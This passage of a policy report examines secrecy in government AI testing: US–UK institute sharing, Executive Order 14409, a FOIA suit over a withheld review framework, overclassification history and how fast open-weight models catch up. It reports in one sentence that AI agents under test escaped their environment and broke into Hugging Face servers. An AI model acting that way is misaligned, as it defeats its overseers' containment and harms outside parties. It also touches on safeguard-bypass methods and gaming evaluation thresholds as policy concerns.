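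This was an easy case for sharing. Moonshot had put the model on the market, the Chrome tasks came from a public benchmark, and the results did not expose an American company's unreleased product. The American models used for comparison were more sensitive, because the institutes tested them with safeguards disabled.

On August 13 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited the joint test in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked why CAISI had lost two leaders and why officials had reportedly blocked it from publishing model assessments, but he did not ask whether they had also limited what it could send to London. The letter is therefore evidence of concern about publication, but not evidence that the private exchange had stopped. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared after the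 reported block began in June.

Britain may contribute more to the exchange than it receives. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. But companies choose which findings to list, and CAISI may have reported some privately.

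A wider group of institutes exchanges much less sensitive material. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare evaluation tools and methods, and they have completed shared guidance on automated testing. In an earlier exercise, the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members wrote 6,000 translated prompts and ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts. All ten could take part because anyone could already download both models.

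Even members with no access to secret tests benefit from this work. If Kenya's institute knows how the British one calculates a margin of error, it can read a British summary more critically. But the network has no public arrangement for sharing classified results, and a document sent to all ten members would be hard to keep secret.

### Washington's request to withhold models from London

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute depends on companies for access because it has no legal power to make them share models. In 2026 it became clear that the institute also depends on Washington. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new Anthropic and OpenAI models. In September, Politico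 reported that the White House had asked both developers not to give new models to the institute until the US government had tested them.

A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organizations without giving it to AISI. The official's reason is plausible for a model that is good at hacking, because it might find flaws in government networks. But delaying a skilled tester also delays the discovery of flaws in the model's safeguards, and American users may already have the model by the time they are found.

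The administration dropped the request within about three weeks of the first report. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reported on October 12 that developers could again give AISI early access. As in 1946, Britain had relied on an understanding that Washington could abandon. This time no statute prevented Washington from restoring it, so the break lasted weeks instead of 12 years. The same flexibility would let the administration repeat the request at any time.

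Britain also renewed its AI security partnership with Canada on October 13. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises more information-sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting." The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose intelligence agencies have long exchanged secrets. The two governments have agreed only to explore joint evaluations and staff exchanges, so the practical effect is still uncertain.

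### The sample evaluation from Washington to London

Suppose the company in the sample evaluation has given its file to CAISI in Washington. AISI in London wants to see the file too, and then wants to pass what it receives to Canada's institute in Ottawa. Who could stop AISI from passing the material on depends on how AISI got it.

| Arrangement | What London receives | Who could veto passing it to Ottawa |
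|---|---|---|
| The company's private agreement with each institute | Whatever the company chooses to send | The company, under its contract; the US government, where export rules require authorization |
| Exchange of unclassified sensitive material | CAISI's questions and findings, plus any company material the company agrees to release | CAISI, if the terms require its consent; the company, for its own material; the US government, under export rules |
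| Classified agreement | CAISI's classified analysis, released to Britain | The US government; Britain too, for anything it adds |

Under private agreements, the company checks whether any answers need an export license, then sends the file to each institute itself, so CAISI doesn't have to pass it to AISI. This is the fastest arrangement, and AISI can discuss mistakes directly with the people who made them. If AISI found 15 wrong answers among the 300, the company could correct its key that day. But a strict confidentiality clause could stop AISI from telling CAISI about a bad result, and the company could give the institutes different versions of the model. Both contracts should therefore let the institutes compare results without asking the company each time.

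In an unclassified exchange, CAISI could send the 50 questions it wrote, marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Under the CUI rule, agencies are to encourage foreign partners to protect such material, but the rule does not bind the partners. CAISI would have to rely on its memorandum and on British law, under which AISI could probably mark the questions "Official-Sensitive" and resist a freedom-of-information request, though a British tribunal could make the final decision on that request. CAISI could not send the company's answer key without permission, because federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. If AISI found an error in the questions, it would tell CAISI, and no one would need a clearance.

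A classified agreement gives the US government the firmest control but covers the least of the original file. An official could classify CAISI's own analysis, for example if it compared the model's answers with intelligence about a terrorist group, but could not simply classify the company's answer key. AISI's cleared biologists in London could read that analysis, but the company's engineers in San Francisco could not, because they have no clearances. If the biologists found that the analysis relied on a wrong answer, they could tell CAISI but not the company. CAISI would have to write a tearline, a version without the classified details, before anyone could fix the model.

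Material that Britain added to a shared test would also be protected. Under the classification order, unauthorized disclosure of information received in confidence from a foreign government is presumed to damage national security. CAISI would therefore need British consent to release a correction Britain had supplied, even if no American official considered it dangerous.

Private agreements that let the institutes talk to each other would work best for most of the sample evaluation. CUI would suit tests that the institutes write themselves, and a classified channel makes sense only for the few findings that depend on intelligence. None of these arrangements guarantees that the company will share its next model.

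### Limited exchange with rivals

China is outside the network of institutes and has no security agreement with the United States that would let it receive classified American tests. Britain and the United States could test Kimi K3 without the Chinese government's cooperation, but they can't do this with a model that a Chinese company has not released. Nuclear rivals faced a similar problem and sometimes solved it by sharing measurements without sharing secret information.

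In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to check the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each invited the other's scientists to measure an explosion at its test site. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed of the crushing indicated the yield. Equipment on the cable blocked signals that might have revealed the bomb's design. The experiment helped the two governments agree on verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

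From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international inspectors worked on a stricter method for checking plutonium from weapons. A detector would measure a sealed container, and an "information barrier" would hide the readings and show only a green or red light. The inspectors would learn whether the plutonium met agreed criteria, but not its exact mass or shape. The governments never put the system into use.

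An AI version could run an agreed test and report only whether a model scored above 60%. In the sample evaluation, a model whose true ability was 62% would score below 60% on about one in four fresh sets of 300 questions, so the reported result would often be wrong near the threshold. A larger difficulty is that a government could submit a weakened model and keep the real one. Inspectors can seal a container of plutonium, but they can't easily prove that a company has no better version of its software. Open-weight models avoid this problem, because both sides can download the same file and check that their copies match.

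Direct contact between laboratories has also worked. In 1992 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore exchanged visits with their Russian counterparts, and scientists from both sides later worked together on unclassified physics and on protecting nuclear material from theft. The cooperation lasted about two decades, until relations broke down over Ukraine. A smaller program with China began in the mid-1990s and included a joint demonstration in Beijing of ways to guard and account for nuclear material. It ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American weapon secrets.

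These programs dealt mainly with safety and security, where each side gained if the other did better. For AI, the closest equivalents are ways to protect model weights from theft, warnings about accidents, and statistical methods for evaluation. Reference answers and elicitation notes would be poor choices to share, because a rival could use them directly. Sharing even safety work carries some risk, since a method for finding a model's weaknesses can help an attacker as well as a developer. The Chinese program suggests that an accusation of spying can end cooperation on subjects unrelated to the alleged theft.

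## Overclassification and the growth of secrecy around AI testing

Classification, compartments and sharing agreements all depend on somebody deciding which information is dangerous. In government, the people who decide have strong reasons to withhold too much. Overclassification means classifying information that doesn't meet the legal test, setting the classification level too high or keeping information secret for too long. American commissions have complained about it for decades, and since June 2026 critics have made similar complaints about the federal government's testing of AI models.

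### Why officials withhold too much

An official who releases a real secret can lose her clearance and her job, and possibly go to prison, but she risks almost nothing by marking a harmless document Secret. Agencies very rarely punish needless classification, although the classification order allows them to discipline people for both mistakes.

In 2010 prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, a former NSA official, with illegally keeping five documents, one of which was a message congratulating staff on a project. Prosecutors dropped the felony charges the next year. J. William Leonard, a former head of ISOO, the office that oversees classification, had studied the message as an expert for the defense. He thought it should never have been classified, and he asked the government to discipline whoever had classified it. ISOO rejected his complaint in 2012. Nobody was punished for classifying the message,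 although Drake had faced years in prison for allegedly keeping it.

These incentives affect careful people too. Suppose a reviewer in the sample evaluation has 100 transcripts, each with a 1% chance of containing a dangerous answer that she has missed. On average only one is dangerous, but if she releases them all, she has a 63% chance of releasing at least one dangerous answer. If her employer would fire her for one dangerous release and would never ask about needless withholding, she will sensibly withhold all 100.

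Copying old markings is also the safe choice for an analyst, because it follows the rules. Questioning a "Secret" marking on an earlier document means spending time challenging a colleague's decision.

Officials sometimes classify documents to hide something embarrassing. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the wartime bomb project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost all without informed consent. On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the commission wrote a memo on medical experiments on humans. He wanted no document released that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits," and told staff to classify such documents Secret. It is unusual to find this motive in writing. Officials began telling the surviving patients only in 1974, and the memo stayed secret until the 1990s.

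### How much is overclassified?

In 1994 Congress created a commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. In its unanimous report of March 1997, the commission described secrecy as a form of government regulation and concluded that, outside nuclear energy, a secret was in practice whatever an official chose to stamp secret. The commission wanted Congress to set the rules for classification by statute, which Congress has not done.

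The commission's work also led to the release of the Venona files, Soviet spy messages that American codebreakers started to read in the 1940s. Soviet intelligence learned of the codebreaking within a few years, so for most of the next half century the secrecy kept evidence about Soviet spies mainly from Americans.

The 9/11 Commission interviewed more than 1,200 people and reported in 2004 that agencies had been too reluctant to share what they knew. It found that officials risked punishment for sharing information but not for failing to share it. It also thought that publicity about the threat in the summer of 2001 might have disrupted the plot.

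Neither commission measured overclassification by randomly sampling documents. The best-known estimates come from officials' impressions and the two small 2006 audits mentioned earlier.

| Who made the estimate | Basis | Share judged needlessly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan | His own experience | About 90% |
| Thomas Kean, chairman of the 9/11 Commission | Classified files he read for the inquiry | About 75% |
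| Carol Haave, a Defense Department security official | Her estimate for a House subcommittee in 2004 | About 50% |
| ISOO auditors | 1,353 records that agencies had pulled from open shelves | 24%, plus 12% questionable |
| Congressional auditors | 111 Pentagon documents, not chosen at random | 26% questioned |

The estimates of overclassification fall as the methods improve. Even the audits don't give a rate for the whole government, but a quarter is a more defensible guess than three-quarters.

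The figure from appeals is higher. From 1996 to the mid-2010s, the interagency panel that hears classification appeals released at least some additional text in roughly 70% of the documents it ruled on. But people appeal when they expect to win, and many of the documents were decades old, so an official may have been right to classify a document in 1965 even if the panel was right to release it in 2005.

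ISOO's other figures measure the size of the classification system better than they measure its mistakes. It estimated that classification cost about $18 billion in fiscal year 2017, but most of that money would be needed to guard real secrets anyway. It also counted tens of millions of classification decisions each year, but these included correct ones, and it stopped publishing the counts after 2017.

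Congress responded to the 9/11 Commission's criticism with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. The law required more training and two rounds of reviews by inspectors general, and let agencies consider accurate classification when awarding bonuses. It added no penalty for needless secrecy. In 2013 the Justice Department's inspector general found mistakes and confusion about the rules, but no sign of widespread misclassification in a limited sample. Despite the reforms, Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, told two senators in January 2022 that flaws in the classification system were harming national security.

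### The case for caution

Defenders of current practice can fairly reply that stories exaggerate the problem, because people outside the government remember a classified congratulatory message but never hear about the thousands of documents that officials classified correctly.

Careless disclosure has also probably killed people. In 1943 Congressman Andrew May told reporters that Japanese depth charges were exploding too shallow to sink American submarines. Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the Pacific, later blamed the remark for the loss of ten submarines and 800 men. Historians doubt that anyone can trace the losses to May, but the remark was dangerous because the Japanese could learn from it what to fix. A detailed account of why an AI model failed at a cyberattack could help an attacker in the same way.

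An official can release a withheld document later but can't take back a published one, which is a good reason to withhold information in doubtful cases. But needless secrecy can also do permanent harm, as it did to the plutonium patients, and it may weaken the protection of real secrets. The Moynihan Commission argued that the government could guard important secrets better if it had fewer of them, because people take a classification marking less seriously when they see it on trivia.

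### Executive Order 14409 and its secret benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The text in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to develop the classified hacking benchmark, on which the NSA director sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model," and to design a voluntary framework for access to such models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners," and could help choose those partners. The order does not describe the framework as classified, and it disclaims any licensing requirement.

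The order does not publicly define a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the definition among the details left open, and also warns that collecting sensitive information about models in federal systems could attract attackers. But AI testing was already partly private before June. The report notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either.

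In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives congressional auditors no role. Smaller companies and outside researchers cannot tell whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently. Her criticism is persuasive because an unclassified summary could report how many models the NSA had assessed and how many had crossed the threshold without revealing any test questions.

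### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources described growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also described a disagreement inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to keep testing models privately.

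Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on June 26. In a letter published by Sen. Budd's office (2026), he supported the effort to secure government systems but asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible." He cited its public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including one from May 1, which helped American companies avoid insecure models. If CAISI stops publishing such reports, DeepSeek can still test its own model, but American companies will lose a source of warnings about its security.

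Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the text is less clear. It allows sharing "as appropriate," then assigns "such a determination" to the director, and that phrase could refer to the threshold alone. A researcher who wanted an assessment might therefore not know whom to ask.

Despite the pause, CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July. But the pause came at an awkward time, because three days after the *Journal*'s story the Commerce Department imposed its export order on Anthropic's models, and a Commerce official later told Congress that analyzing the risk was CAISI's job.

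### An unclassified framework that stayed private

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On August 3 a White House official said that the framework was unclassified but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies involved in the process would receive the details.

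Some of the contents leaked anyway, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that wants the text released, collects the press accounts. The framework reportedly leaves out open models and covers closed models whose advanced capabilities could threaten national security, without clearly defining "advanced" or the threat. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and restrict its own employees' use. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review.

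Critics in both parties wanted the rest published. Semafor (2026) reported in September that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had signed a letter asking for publication. In a letter published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), senators asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. One critic quoted in Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) saw possible reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works."

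Reed Albergotti of Semafor was less concerned, arguing that the government knows less about AI safety than private researchers do and has little to hide yet. In his view, the framework mainly gives officials an early look at new hacking abilities, which they would want to keep private anyway. He may be right about how much the government knows, but that weakens the case for secrecy. If the review is rudimentary, outside experts could improve it, and companies relying on a "reviewed" model should know how little the review involved.

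Allies also have an interest in the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on October 13, lists as unanswered whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain had just gone several weeks without early access to new American models because of a White House request.

### The records request

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It also asked what the framework's legal authority was and who was taking part, and asked the same about GOLD EAGLE, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days, and Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

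Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) contrasted the government's secrecy with how companies handled a serious accident. In July, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. Outside evaluators could study how the accident happened, but they couldn't find out whether the government's new review would catch a similar problem.

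The first release of documents came by mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted. He could learn little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussion.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement on producing documents. On October 30 the government nevertheless refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list:

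| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming trusted partners | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity statute; confidential business information |

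The national security exemption covers only properly classified information. In August an official had called the framework unclassified, so either that official was wrong or somebody classified at least part of it later. The classification order lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time, and the agency's head, deputy head or senior security official must personally take part in or direct the decision. A judge would therefore want to know who classified the framework and when. The government's letter also warned of "grave damage," which falls between the order's tests for Secret ("serious" damage) and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave" damage).

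The other exemptions have weaknesses too. The cybersecurity statute protects threat information and defensive measures that companies and agencies share, which doesn't obviously include a procedure written by the government. The privilege for the president's communications with advisers can cover final documents, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development because the government had circulated it widely as policy. The administration has shown the AI framework to private companies, which makes the privilege harder to defend.

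The refusal to release the draft executive order is more ordinary, since the draft includes discussion with government lawyers. But the government identified that draft as its record on the legal authority for both programs, which suggests it has no final document explaining the authority, or did not find one. There appears to have been no ruling on the refusal by early December.

### Hazards, gaming and scrutiny

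Officials could have three different reasons for this secrecy, and the evidence for each is different.

Some of the material is probably hazardous. A test of hacking ability may contain working attacks, and criminals could use a detailed assessment to choose a model. The concern about Mythos supports withholding some of CAISI's results but not pausing all public reports, because CAISI can leave out dangerous details, as it presumably did in July. The seven-page framework is unlikely to contain an attack method. It might reveal how the government secures the models it borrows, but an official could remove those passages and release the rest.

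Secrecy can also stop developers from gaming the test, either by training on its questions or by aiming just below the exact threshold to avoid review. This is a strong reason to keep the benchmark secret and a fairly good one for the threshold. But it hardly applies to the framework, because the administration has already shared the text with the companies best placed to exploit it. The most obvious loophole, that a developer can avoid review by releasing its model openly, is also public.

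The evidence that officials want to avoid scrutiny is circumstantial. The official who declined to publish the framework in August gave reporters no security reason. Nobody has published a statement of the framework's legal authority, and the claim that it was classified became public only after the lawsuit. But there is no 2026 equivalent of Haywood's memo. Officials may be copying the habits of the intelligence agencies they work with, or trying to win the argument over which agency tests AI models. Even if they are acting in good faith, the public can't tell which of these explanations is right while the text stays secret.

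The government says the names of the trusted partners come from developers' confidential customer lists, and publishing them could also show attackers where to find an unreleased model. It could keep the names secret and still publish how it chooses partners.

### Four remedies and a random audit

Among remedies for overclassification, end dates have the best record. In 1995 President Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most historically valuable records automatically after 25 years unless they could justify an exception. Agencies had declassified an average of about 13 million pages a year from 1980 to 1994, and they declassified about 200 million a year in 1996 and 1997. The rule worked because records were now released, rather than kept secret, when an agency did nothing.

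A 25-year limit would be useless for AI models, but much shorter ones would be practical. Once a developer releases a model, attackers can test it themselves, so CAISI could publish its main findings within 90 days of release unless an official signed an extension. The NSA could publish an old threshold after replacing it. Attack methods that still worked would need a longer limit.

Naming the person who decides would take little effort. Unnamed sources disclosed the order to CAISI, and critics had no signed decision to challenge. A named official would at least have to defend the pause to Congress. Naming officials probably wouldn't change much by itself, since classified documents already identify their classifiers and overclassification persists.

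An outside appeal would put more pressure on that official. The appeals panel's record shows that people from other agencies often see less need for secrecy than the agency that owns the document. But the panel's cases can take years, and it reviews only classified information. Its rules also exclude some material from the sitting president's advisers, and that exclusion might cover the framework. An appeal over AI testing material would need a deadline of perhaps 30 days and reviewers with the right expertise, such as the independent assessors that Mingyan Liu has proposed.

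Agencies could also publish counts of what they withhold. The list in the Protect Democracy case gives titles, dates and page numbers without revealing the contents, but getting it took a lawsuit. Suppose CAISI completed 20 assessments in a year and published two. It could report that it had withheld 12 because of hazardous content, four to protect a test and two at a developer's request. Congress could then ask about the 12 withheld as hazardous. Counts are easy to misread, however, because one withheld report may matter more than 50 withheld emails, and an agency can choose the most respectable reason for withholding each document.

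A random audit would check those reasons. In the sample evaluation, the company withholds all 300 reference answers as hazardous. An outside biologist could draw 30 at random and might find that nine are ordinary textbook facts. The best estimate would then be that the company had mislabeled 90 of the 300 answers, or 30%, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The company could still keep those answers private to protect the test, but it would have to give that as the reason and release them when it retired the test.

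## Why private, openly studied models fit state secrecy badly

A random audit can find answers that never needed protection. Other secrets need protection at first but expire early, because someone outside the system works out the same thing. Nuclear secrets usually took years or decades to expire this way, while a secret about what an AI model can do may last only a few months.

### What made nuclear secrecy partly workable

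Nuclear secrecy never worked completely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies at Los Alamos. But several conditions made nuclear secrets easier to keep, and few of them hold for AI in late 2026.

Governments owned nuclear weapons work, so officials could vet nearly everyone who could design a bomb and prosecute them if they talked. Private companies build the leading AI models, and most of their employees have never signed a government secrecy agreement.

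Soviet designers also kept their work secret, so American secrecy still kept bomb designs from other countries after 1949. Some foreign AI laboratories, however, now publish their model weights. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights lets other organizations run the model on their own machines, which gives Moonshot a commercial reason to be open. American classification rules do not bind the company.

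A nuclear weapon also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. More than 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants that produced these materials, and only about 4% to Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment used open sources to produce a credible bomb design in under three years, but a real group with that design would still have lacked the fissile material to build it.

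AI has a similar barrier in some subjects but not others. Someone who wants to use a biological weapon still needs a pathogen, a laboratory and practical skill, while a hacker needs little more than a model and a computer. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

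Anyone can test a public AI model, whereas few outsiders could check a claim about a bomb. The research group Epoch AI, which published Lee's work, did not need the developer's permission to test GLM 5.3. SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave an earlier version hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If CAISI had classified its own results for that model, SaferAI could still have published similar ones, and CAISI's staff could not have said publicly whether SaferAI's were right.

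Weapons also change more slowly than AI models. The W76 warhead entered service in 1978 and is still in use, so a secret about it can matter for half a century. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within six months.

### How long a secret about a capability lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

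The 93-day figure overstates how long a secret about a capability lasts, because the secret ends when the open model is released. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, 64 days after Fable 5.1 appeared. The other 29 days passed between that release and Raschka's measurement. The delay varies by model, and Raschka puts it at 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

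Open models are further behind on hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, Britain's AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long attacks in simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker because it used fewer tests.

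These lags are short compared with the wait for a clearance, which averages 197 days for Secret and 243 for Top Secret. If the company in the sample evaluation discovers a dangerous ability 60 days before releasing its model, and an outside biologist applies for a clearance that day, an average wait would end months after the release.

| When an open model matches the ability | How long the secret lasts | Time left after a Secret clearance | Time left after a Top Secret clearance |
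|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months after release | 151 days | None (46 days too late) | None (92 days too late) |
| 7 months after release | 273 days | 76 days | 30 days |

With the shorter lag, the biologist gets her clearance after anyone can download a model with the same ability. An agency can avoid most of this delay by using people who already hold clearances. Secret testing is therefore practical for a permanent government team, but not when the agency unexpectedly needs a specialist who has no clearance.

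Some secrets will last longer than the table suggests. An open model can match a closed one overall but remain far behind on one dangerous subject. Developers may also train their models to do well on public tests, which may make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. With a ten-month lag, the biologist would have about four months left after getting a Top Secret clearance. Raschka's dates also cover only public models, and companies may discover an ability long before they release a model that has it.

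### What secrecy can still protect

Even a short delay before open models match the most capable closed ones can be useful. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models have made it pointless to argue over access to those closed models. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and points out that developers can't withdraw weights after releasing them. A software maker that learns about a flaw four months before attackers can find it has time to fix it. But the delay helps only if the software maker is told, and an agency that keeps the finding in a compartment for those four months wastes the time that secrecy was meant to provide.

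Closed weights and unreleased models are comparatively easy to keep secret because outsiders can't access the models to test them. The company's own security provides most of the protection, although the government can help by catching spies.

Elicitation methods can become more valuable after open models catch up. A trick for getting past one model's safeguards loses its value when the company fixes the weakness, but a general method may work on many models. An attacker whose open model finished only nine of the sample evaluation's 40 long tasks could try the prompts and tools that helped the company's model finish 22.

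Reference answers also keep much of their value, because an attacker without expertise can't tell an open model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

Secrecy might also make open models lag further behind closed ones, because developers of open models learn from published research and can train on closed models' answers. Nobody appears to have measured this effect. Secrecy would also deprive outside safety researchers of the same information.

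### Secrecy orders on private inventions

Outside the nuclear field, the government's main power to stop private inventors from disclosing their own work comes from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows a patent application to defense agencies if he thinks that publishing a private invention might harm national security. If one of the agencies decides that disclosure would be harmful, the Commissioner must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

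An order normally lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Someone who breaks an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which uses Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. Most orders cover inventions with some government connection. Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders from 2020 through 2024, about 11%, and none in 2024. The video *Your patent sucks*, a less authoritative source, gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors for fiscal year 2025.

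Few secrecy orders seem to end at their yearly renewal. The Patent Office lifted only 40 in fiscal year 2024, fewer than 1% of those in force. Outsiders can't judge whether the rest are justified, because the government has not released its current criteria. Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that a 1971 list of subjects for review included solar generators and inflatable boats. The government blacked out nearly all of the 2009 version, although Britain had released a similar list with few redactions the year before.

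An inventor can claim compensation once the Patent Office tells her that it would grant the patent without the order. The agency behind the order can agree to a full settlement with her. If they can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and under the U.S. Code she can sue for the rest. Her main difficulty is proving how much she would have earned from an invention that the order stopped her from selling. Nestor quotes a 1980 House report that called the right to compensation "more illusory than real."

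Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic are among the few private inventors known to have received any money. They had designed a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, and the government eventually lifted the secrecy orders and paid them $63,000. They had also argued that the orders violated their freedom of speech, but the court would not hear that claim because the orders had ended. If an inventor sues while an order is still in force, the government may use its state secrets privilege to block the evidence. Nestor concludes that the courts have hardly tested whether the Act is constitutional.

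The Act could apply to an evaluation method only if the company sought a patent on it. Software that automatically finds better prompts might count as an invention, but a set of questions and answers would not. If the company in the sample evaluation applied for a patent on such software and received a standard secrecy order, it would need permission to explain the software to a newly hired engineer. The three foreign evaluators would still know how the software worked if they had used it before the order.

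The company could avoid a secrecy order by keeping the software as a trade secret or by publishing it. Nestor quotes the NSA's director saying in 1979 that there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if an inventor had published in academic journals.

Congress could extend the Act to evaluation material that nobody wants to patent. Orders under the Act apply to a particular invention, must be renewed and let the inventor claim payment, so they are fairer than a born-secret rule. But a one-year term is longer than the lags measured so far, and judging by the present system, officials would probably renew most orders.

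### Secrecy that scientists ran themselves

Early in 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. One of them, Leo Szilard, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he asked colleagues in several countries not to publish results showing whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused and published its estimate in *Nature* that April. Szilard and his American colleagues then published too. The Paris paper prompted German scientists to tell their government that a bomb might be possible.

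A second attempt worked better. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, a step toward plutonium, and British scientists protested. That year the physicist Gregory Breit organized a committee under the National Research Council, a private scientific body. Journal editors sent it papers on fission, and it asked authors to delay the sensitive ones. The committee had no legal power, but authors could delay publication and still get credit for a discovery because the journals recorded when each paper arrived. Many of the papers appeared after the war.

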